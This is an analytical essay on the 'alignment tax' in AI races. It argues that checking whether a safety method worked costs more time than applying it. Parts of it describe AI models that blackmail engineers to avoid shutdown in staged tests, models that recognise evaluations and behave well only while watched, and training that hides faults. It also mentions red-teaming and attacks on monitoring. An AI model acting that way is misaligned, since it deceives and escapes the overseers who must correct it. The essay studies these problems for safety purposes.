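# Building safety in versus checking that it worked: where the cost falls in an AI race

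## What safety costs an AI developer

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build the most capable AI systems, in which each competitor expects to lose money, influence or security by slowing down. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer in a race has a reason to do less of it than it would alone. The more money and time the work takes, the stronger that reason is. The developer has to apply a method meant to make its system safer, and then check whether the method worked. Applying the method may take days, while checking it may take weeks or months. People who call safety cheap or expensive are not always talking about the same part of the work.

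### Races and leads

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

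A developer's *lead* is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. Time is a convenient measure because ability has no natural unit. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. Epoch AI also gives the gap as four months, which is easier to understand for people who don't work with the index.

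Measuring a lead in months has a second advantage, which is that delays from safety work can be measured in the same unit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead if the rival kept going.

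Competition can also encourage responsible practices. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice wins recruits because of it, and rivals who lose those recruits become more interested in the practice. He thinks this effect is strong, though he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

### The alignment tax

An AI system is *aligned* when it pursues what its developers and users intend. The *alignment tax* is everything a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one of the same ability. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site for researchers, counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. An aligned model that costs a billion dollars carries no tax if an unaligned model of equal ability would have cost the same. When the tax is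 zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Eliezer Yudkowsky had a page in 2017 on the claim that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. The entry also cites a 2020 talk in which Paul Christiano described two ways to deal with the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making the algorithms developers already use easier to align, or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align.

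Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The *performance tax* is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. Leike proposed measuring this loss by how much more computing the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it has to write two answers to every question and submit the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. The tax can also be negative. Alignment training has sometimes raised a model's scores on standard tests, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to untrained models of similar size.

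The *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate a model's answers. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time a developer needs to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, into a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike wanted all three low partly for commercial reasons. Customers who care about some ability will move to a competitor whose model has more of it, and switching is easy. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both rivals were more widely used. Leike pointed out that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

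This scheme counts checking under time-to-deployment rather than as its own category. Leike listed seven steps that developers went through at the time: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning, collecting comparisons, training reward models, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and human evaluations. Only the last is mainly meant to find out how the model turned out. One step in seven was reasonable for InstructGPT, since the evaluations Leike cited asked people which of two models' answers they preferred, and people can answer that quickly. But the definition leaves a gap, because it counts time only until the model is sufficiently aligned, and a developer may not know that it is until some time later.

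Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) helps show when such a delay matters. It separates three ways a safe system must compete with its rivals: *performance-competitiveness* (how well it does the relevant tasks), *cost-competitiveness* (how cheap it is to build and run) and *date-competitiveness* (how soon it can exist). Which of these decides the winner depends on the scenario. In one, a single project's AI improves so fast that whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, and a rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses because it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, and the date hardly matters.

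Kokotajlo also offered a "hot take" that training advanced AI systems to have human values would be cheap and barely reduce performance, but would be slow because it is hard to get right. A developer that waits until such a method works can lose a race decided by timing, even if the method costs almost nothing.

### Implementation cost and verification cost

Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes reports that a program runs after failing to get it to run. The staff write a few thousand examples of an assistant admitting failure and train the model further on them, which is called *fine-tuning*. This training takes three days, and afterwards the model makes almost no false reports on the test that revealed the problem.

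Two explanations fit that result equally well. The model may have become more honest about failure, or it may have learned to recognise this sort of test and give the answer that the examples rewarded, while behaving as before elsewhere. To find out which is true, the staff need to run new tests that do not resemble the examples, study the model's internal workings, and watch it do real work for a period. Together, these could easily take weeks. The three days are part of the *implementation cost*, the part of the alignment tax that a developer spends on applying a safety method, while the weeks are part of the *verification cost*, the part spent finding out whether the method worked.

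Published measurements support the worry about test answers. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviewed Anthropic's published figures for its Claude models. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to score transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts scored high on a measure of whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

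The split between implementation and verification differs from Leike's categories. Verification, for example, imposes both a development tax, in testers' wages and computing, and a time-to-deployment tax, in the days testing takes. Some work is also both implementation and verification. Before a training run, Anthropic screens the practice tasks a model will learn from, looking for ones that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff fixed numerous faults this way, which is implementation. The company then cited the screening as part of its evidence that the model was safe, which is verification. Some expenses will always fall under both headings, but the pure cases differ enough for the distinction to be useful.

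Implementing safety and checking that it worked differ most in how far money can shorten them. *Serial time* is calendar time that no additional people or computers can shorten. A developer can run 10,000 test questions at once on more machines, but it cannot learn in a day how a model behaves over a month of continuous use. Repairs also have to happen in order, because staff must find a fault and retrain the model before they can test the version they mean to use. Implementation has serial steps too, as Leike's list shows, although OpenAI had shortened its sequence by reusing data and code.

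### What checking consists of

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that testing before release is standard for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for building the next model, before or without public release. A model at that stage may be writing the company's code and running its experiments. So a developer has at least two decisions to make after training, whether to use the model internally and whether to release it. Each decision has its own *testing window*, the days between having a testable version and making the decision.

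Checking starts before either decision. Anthropic screens practice tasks and monitors what a model does during training. It admits that the screening did not catch every faulty task in time for Mythos Preview.

Once a testable version exists, *capability tests* measure what the model could do if it tried, or if a user asked it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model) gives a typical result. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Developers need other evidence about what a model is inclined to do. Capability tests show how good that evidence has to be, because they show how much would be at stake if the inclinations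 were bad.

*Behavioural audits* test a model's inclinations. Investigators, many of them now automated, put the model through a large number of staged situations and check the transcripts for deception, sabotage or other misconduct. A developer can run an audit before internal deployment and again on each later version. In *red-teaming*, other testers try to provoke failures by looking for wordings that get past a model's safeguards, or for ways a misbehaving model could escape notice. Work on safeguards against misuse by customers mostly comes shortly before release, whereas monitoring a company's own AI agents matters from the first day of internal use. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its internal agents.

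Outside evaluators can come in at either stage. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and its tests of Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's view that the model posed little risk from automated AI research. Checks on internal use are newer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Outside checking may soon be routine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

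The last component is a *written safety argument*, which uses all this evidence to argue that the risk is acceptable. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It applied the answers to six specific routes to harm, including sabotaging safety research and planting hidden flaws in code, and concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the format had grown, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. Because the argument depends on every earlier check, a developer can draft it early but cannot finish it until the results are in.

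Some of the evidence about a model comes only from using it, so a developer that wants this evidence has to accept some of the risk before the checking is complete. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example. The company had introduced a 24-hour alignment review that a model must go through before broader use as an agent inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates the first internal use to 24 February. The company published the card and the written risk argument six weeks later, on 7 April, when its staff were already using the model heavily and a small set of outside customers had access. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour came to light only during the monitored internal use that followed the review. This was partly because testers find it hard to reproduce long stretches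 of work on a live network.

The dates also make leads harder to measure. A rival who relied on Anthropic's publications would have dated the model six weeks later than Anthropic's own researchers did.

Many people hope that technical progress will remove the danger from the race, because competing developers would adopt alignment unprompted if it cost little. Whether they would depends on whether implementation or verification costs more, and on which one competition pushes developers to cut. These questions are separate. Developers might pay for verification in full even if it is the larger cost, because customers or a regulator insist. They might also skip it when it costs little, since a customer can notice a model that performs badly but cannot easily notice that nobody ran a test.

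## The view that cheap alignment would defuse the race

The *race-defusal argument* is that competing developers will adopt alignment unprompted if it costs little, and that the race will then stop being dangerous. Its starting point is that developers gain nothing from an AI system that disobeys them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano said that a big part of why people won't build unaligned AI is that "they don't want to", and that people can do more about the danger when the evidence for it is stronger.

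An unregulated airline would be in a similar position. It wouldn't want its planes to crash, and it would skimp on maintenance only because maintenance is expensive and rivals who skimp can sell cheaper tickets. If maintenance were free, every airline would do it, no matter how fierce the competition was.

### Why developers would pay a small tax

In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) asked EA Forum users what to do if AI improves gradually and several developers stay near the front. Addison expected the leading companies to have a growing economic incentive to ignore safety. A commenter called Mauricio asked why they would, since companies want safe products and want to hire talented people, some of whom care about safety. Mauricio added that gradual progress leaves time for small and medium-sized accidents, which would frighten customers and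 regulators. Companies that expected this would have a reason to give safety some attention beforehand.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, listed similar motives in the same discussion. Developers want their systems to stay under their control, and they worry about lawsuits, their reputations and employees who care about their children. If safety added only 1 per cent to training time, Byrnes wrote, maybe all of them would accept that. He thought the prospects were much worse if safety required a hundred times as much computing "plus an extra 3 years of pre-deployment test protocols".

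So Byrnes, who wanted the tax to be as low as possible for these reasons, already counted testing as part of it. A method that adds only 1 per cent to training time but then needs three years of tests does not have a low tax by his reckoning.

Addison had assumed an alignment tax of about 10 per cent. A few young companies might accept that, but people who rise to run trillion-dollar companies don't usually give away a tenth of the budget, and it would take a lot of public pressure to change their minds. This does little to undermine the race-defusal argument. Its supporters can agree that competition makes companies reluctant to accept a 10 per cent tax, since that is why they want a smaller one.

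Some developers might willingly accept a larger alignment tax. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a developer who would rather lose to a rival than have either of them accidentally release an unfriendly AI. Such a developer has much less reason to cut corners on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's formal race model includes a measure of how much each team minds losing to another.

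Byrnes also argued that developers have to agree that a method works before they all adopt it, even if it costs little. He thought ten years of gradual progress might be enough if somebody immediately found a solution that was free, simple and convincing to others. Otherwise, reaching agreement could add years or even decades, because standards committees, regulators and treaty negotiators all work slowly. Persuading a rival that a method works is a form of verification, and it may require better evidence than the inventor needed.

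### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's two strategies for dealing with the alignment tax, getting developers to pay it and reducing it, come from a 2019 talk whose slides he posted as *AI alignment landscape*. An Alignment Newsletter summary posted under the slides divides strategy and policy work into work that improves people's ability to pay the tax and work that improves their ability to handle AI's effects on the world. It adds that better coordination can often help with both.

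Reducing the alignment tax and persuading developers to accept it are complementary strategies. Suppose persuasion and agreements can get each developer to give up two months of its lead. If alignment takes six months, the developers will refuse. If research cuts that to six weeks, they will accept without further persuasion. The race-defusal argument describes the extreme case, in which research shrinks the tax so much that no persuasion is needed.

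Christiano did not assume that a developer can easily tell whether alignment has succeeded. In the interview with AI Impacts, he distinguished two arguments that alignment is hard. One is that developers lack a test of whether an AI did the right thing, so they cannot select for AIs that do. The other is that an AI may behave well for the wrong reasons, so developers cannot tell a good AI from a bad one even when they know what good behaviour is. According to the newsletter summary, developers may still need verification, transparency and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail) to ensure that the alignment is reliable.

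He was more hopeful about these techniques than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment. His hope is a forecast about research, and it could prove wrong even if alignment methods become very cheap to apply.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Leike had already noted that the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay from the company AE Studio, urges researchers to look for alignment methods with a negative tax. Even a developer with no interest in safety would use such a method, because leaving it out would make its product worse.

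The essay's main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF made models' answers less toxic and dangerous and made the models better at tasks and conversation. The leading developers all adopted it, probably because they could not compete without it rather than because they feared a catastrophe.

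Another example is rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The essay credits this technique for a fourfold improvement by OpenAI's o1 models on a difficult test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A reader replied that OpenAI's documentation neither confirmed nor ruled out use of the technique, so this example is weaker than RLHF. The essay also expresses hope for AI systems that count other people's interests among their own goals, which might make them safer and better at cooperating. It describes the whole idea of a negative tax as "fairly speculative and optimistic", and RLHF as unlikely to scale.

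Others have since made the commercial case more confidently. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* addresses policymakers and investors who associate safety with paperwork and lost market share. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

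Several readers of the 2024 essay objected to how it weighed the benefits and drawbacks of alignment. RLHF usually trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, and one reader suspected that the helpfulness training improves the model's ability while the harmlessness training reduces it. Users do complain when a model refuses a request. The same reader had proposed making AI agents think through the consequences of an action before taking it. An agent that also considers ethics takes slightly longer than one that considers only cost and effectiveness, so a small alignment tax remains.

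Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest dangerous AI remained easier to build than the easiest safe one. The authors agreed. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a negative alignment tax will defuse the race, because a developer in a hurry will compare those two systems and will not care about the average benefit.

A further objection was that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so a model will look aligned afterwards whether or not it is. The reply was that current models would be more dangerous without RLHF, because they might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Both sides can be right, since RLHF can improve a model's behaviour and also make the remaining faults harder to find. In that case, RLHF takes few resources to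 apply but increases the resources needed to check that it worked.

### The race to the top

A cheap method still has to reach every competitor. Dario Amodei's "Race to the Top" describes how it could. Companies can adopt technical safety methods that others publish, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Competition for recruits also spreads good practices, and Amodei encourages this by asking people who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

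Amodei gave examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic funded research into the inner workings of models for about four years before it had any commercial value, and published the results for others to use. It was also the first company to issue a *responsible scaling policy*, a commitment to measure how dangerous its models are becoming and to tighten security and restrictions on their use accordingly. Amodei said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

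According to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. That is a long time in an industry where leads last a few months. The essay accepts that competition can make companies safer, as when OpenAI and Anthropic rushed to fix models that customers had found untrustworthy. But it argues that this pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely, and it calls for rules that set a minimum standard for all of them. This seems right to the extent that one careless developer with a powerful enough model could cause a disaster on its own.

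It is also hard to tell how much rivals actually imitated Anthropic. The commentary *Two Anthropics* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed similar frameworks anyway. It adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic the more successfully it competes with them for revenue and contracts. Amodei acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

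Even where practices spread, some are easier to copy well than others. A rival that adopts a published training method can use the same procedure. Adopting a scaling policy, however, commits the rival to running tests, and the quality of those tests depends on how much time and effort it puts into them.

### The premises of the argument

Written out in full, the race-defusal argument looks like this:

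1. Developers would rather have an aligned system than an unaligned one of the same ability.
2. They skip alignment only when it costs enough to hurt them in the race.
3. Research can bring the cost of alignment close to zero, and every competitor can get hold of the method.
4. *Unstated:* a developer who has applied the method knows that it worked.
5. So every competitor will align its systems unprompted, and the race will stop being dangerous.

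The unstated premise is easy to miss because "alignment" can mean either a method or its result. Developers want the result, a system that does what they intend, but research makes only the method cheap. A developer that can't tell whether the method worked may see good behaviour in a few quick tests and release a system it would have held back had it known more.

Amodei himself rejects the premise, at least for tests before release. He said in 2025 that a company can have its researchers attack a model and ask government institutes to test it, but that "there's no way to be sure" what it will do. He thinks nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it.

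One way to repair the argument is to include verification in the cost of alignment, as Byrnes did. A developer that has covered the full cost then has good evidence that its system is aligned, and the argument no longer needs the unstated premise. But the claim that research can bring the cost close to zero becomes much more ambitious, because research must also make testing cheap and quick, and a better training method might not help with that at all.

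The other way to repair the argument is to weaken its conclusion. A developer may adopt a free method merely because it might help, just as the airline would fit a free part that probably makes engines safer. Suppose that five developers each build one powerful model, and that each model has an independent 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. The probability that at least one is misaligned is 97 per cent. If all five developers use a free method that reduces each model's chance of being misaligned to 10 per cent, but don't check the results, that probability falls to 41 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a method can be well worth adopting and still leave a risk that few people would accept.

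If the method spreads because one company published it, its failures may not be independent. In the extreme case, it works for all five models or for none. The chance of any failure is then only 10 per cent, but a failure would leave all five models misaligned, and no developer would have an aligned model to help deal with the others.

The benefit could also disappear if developers trust the method too much. A company that would have kept an untreated model away from its own servers might give a treated model full access to them. The treated model would fail less often, but each failure could do far more damage.

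The negative tax is the strongest reason to expect developers to adopt a method, because a company would use it to improve performance even if it thought the safety benefits were imaginary. For the same reason, adoption is weak evidence that a system is safe. A company that adopts a method to improve performance will measure performance, and customers may demand some reliability checks, but neither requires looking for rare or hidden misbehaviour.

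Another surviving version relies on learning from use. If faults show up early and do little harm, as Mauricio expected of many accidents, developers can release a model, see what goes wrong and repair it, so they don't need to know beforehand that the method worked. This plan is reasonable for a model that gives bad medical advice or writes faulty code, but poor for the case Christiano described to AI Impacts, in which an AI behaves well so that people will trust it and it can betray them later. He expected researchers to learn from more powerful systems whether this happens, and evidence from an early, weak system would be valuable. But if the first clear case involves a system that already has a great deal of power, developers will discover the failure when it is too late to repair it.

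People who work on such methods sometimes accept this limit. The speaker in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a 2023 conference talk, later conceded that plans like the one it described were probably not robust enough to meet the safety standards that Beth Barnes, who was developing standards for AI companies, would like to see. The speaker saw an alignment researcher's job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and thought it was someone else's job to keep them out of situations that put the methods under a lot of strain.

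## The view that checking safety costs more than building it in

If most of the work of alignment is in finding out whether a method worked, the alignment tax stays large even when the method is easy to apply. People who hold this view expect the tax to remain however much training improves, and they expect much of it to be time that developers spend on checking.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) One project takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 per cent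 more serial time, or two more years if that is less. If the careless project took three years, the careful one would take at least four and a half. Leads in AI are a matter of months, so any developer would lose first place with a delay that long.

Most of the support for this claim comes from other kinds of engineering. A space probe needs extraordinary checks because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free code by reviewing every element several times, at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work much faster if they operated on large plants and killing a tenth of them were acceptable. Yudkowsky concluded that alignment could be "easy in theory" and still take 50% longer in practice.

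The page's summary attributes the delay to extra code, extra testing and giving up the fastest way of doing things. But the full page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, lists ten sources of delay specific to AI, mostly about building the system. The careful project writes extra parts for real value alignment, avoids huge neural networks where people need to inspect a part, and keeps its work off rented servers. It also builds monitoring tools, including a separate AI to inspect the main one. Only two items are plainly about checking the system before deployment. One, the last on the list, reads "The good project perhaps does a tad more testing". In the other, programmers talk at length with the AI about what it expects its actions to cause, while colleagues slow it down to examine its thoughts.

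This balance reflects the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which programmers would assemble from parts they understood. Developers now train one large network instead, and much of the careful construction on the list has no counterpart in their work. They use fine-tuning, which may take days. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about how long implementation takes today. If a delay of 50 per cent remains, most of it probably comes from testing, which the list barely mentions.

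### How many trials show that a failure is rare

Testing becomes expensive when the failure in question is rare. Suppose a model does something disastrous on a fraction p of its tasks, and testers give it n independent tasks of the kind it will meet in use. The chance that they see no disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do see none, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

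(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials, and a bound of 1 in a million takes 3 million. If there is one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

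Better alignment makes verification more expensive. If a developer reduces its model's disaster rate from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000, it needs at least 300,000 trials to prove the improvement, whereas 3,000 would have been enough to support a claim of the original rate.

If an AI agent's tasks last eight hours each, testing it on 30,000 tasks takes 240,000 hours of running time, or ten days with 1,000 copies running at once. For 3 million tasks, 1,000 copies would need about 2.7 years, but 100,000 copies could finish in ten days. A developer can therefore shorten the running time by using more computers. But someone also has to find out what the agents did, because a hidden flaw in a program may not be obvious from the result. If a person spends ten minutes on each transcript, reviewing 30,000 transcripts in a year would take about three people, and reviewing 3 million would take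 about 300.

A bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be enough either, because a model that performs a million tasks a day could meet it and still cause a hundred disasters a day.

Existing tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, can at best show that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 174. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

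Testers can do better than this by choosing their tests well. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If an unsafe model produces a harm once in 1,000 prompts, a single failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that don't produce the harm. The percentages are invented, though, and to measure real ones researchers would need models that they already knew to be safe or unsafe.

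Extrapolation is another way to reduce the number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to forecast what will happen over billions of queries. This needs far fewer test queries than the rule of three, but the developer has to assume that the pattern continues beyond the data and that future queries will resemble past ones.

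Safety is harder to check when an agent can make repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines dangerous tasks that an agent has to complete in several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Suppose testers start an agent ten times at each step of a four-step task, and it fails every time. They can then be 97.5 per cent confident that an agent in use has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task, but only up to a certain number of attempts at individual steps. That limit is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in use than it was in the test, which the test itself cannot establish.

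Developers' published results can be hard to fit into such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at reports of zero or nearly zero dangerous outcomes. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks, with the model given 30 tries at each, so neither count is a number of independent trials. The paper looked at one early example from each developer, so it does not show how common the problem is.

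### Cars and aircraft

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

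That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. A few million miles would give useful evidence about injuries and crashes, because they are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone, and that the safer the cars became, the harder their safety would be to measure.

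Critical aircraft systems face a stricter standard, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that engineers can achieve such reliability more often than they can demonstrate it. Someone who knows nothing about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. For even odds on a billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

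A method's record gives a developer only limited grounds for avoiding all this. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has worked on all n products so far. If nothing else is known about it, the probability that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An alignment method that had worked on all five previous models would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance, or about 86 per cent, of working on the sixth. This estimate is generous, because the sixth model may differ from the others in some way that matters, and the calculation assumes that somebody verified the first five.

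Repairs bring diminishing returns. In the testing of one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can only gain confidence that it hasn't by running the program for a long time again.

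Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But a developer who relies on simulation also has to trust the simulator and whatever decides which results count as failures. They thought their basic message still held.

### Why testing is hard to finish

A developer can reuse an alignment method on its next model at little extra cost, but it has to test each new model again because the earlier results describe the previous one. Since the industry releases new models every few months, verification is a recurring expense.

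Some of the checking also has to be done in sequence. If a fault appears in the tenth week of a three-month trial, the developer has to repair it and then either restart the trial or accept less evidence about the repaired version than it wanted about the original.

Testing also has no natural stopping point, whereas implementation ends with the training run. More trials can always tighten the bound, though a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many. A manager who wants to stop early can argue that the next round will probably find nothing, and will usually be right. A developer can commit to a number of trials in advance, but then it has to defend that number while its rivals are free to set a lower one.

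More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when people are watching. Holden Karnofsky discussed this problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He wished that AI safety research were like car safety research, where a crash test shows fairly well what would happen in a real crash. He gave four reasons why a good result on an AI safety test can be misleading.

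He called one of them the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. If researchers train a model to deceive people less and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. The King Lear problem is that an AI may behave well while people have power over it and badly once they don't. Lear judged his daughters by how they treated him when he still had a kingdom to give away. Researchers cannot safely test what an AI would do with a real chance to take control.

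Karnofsky's other two reasons concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Studying today's AI may be like studying human medicine using only lab mice, because today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous. Nobody has experience with systems far more capable than people, so he compared preparing for them to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

The rule of three holds only if the tasks in the test are like the tasks in use. If a model can recognise a test, even 3 million clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. Karnofsky compared this to Volkswagen programming its engines to control emissions fully only in the laboratory. He guessed that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. Testers cannot run the equivalent of a road test when the behaviour they fear is an AI seizing power,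 and they often cannot work out what is going on inside the AI.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has since become more positive about safety research. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports his view that the research used to be frustrating and theoretical but now offers plenty of concrete work. Some of that work may make tests more trustworthy. Until it does, the developer needs evidence other than good behaviour in tests, and it is hard to budget for methods that researchers are still inventing.

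### A fix that passed its own test

Anthropic has described a case in which an easy fix seemed to work until a second check showed its limits. In 2025 the company put AI models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter of two accounts of how the company addressed the problem.

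*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the longer account. Its three tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on those. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new responses with added instructions that led the assistant to reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Using almost three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

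A developer with only these three tests might well have stopped there. But Anthropic also had an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, and training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

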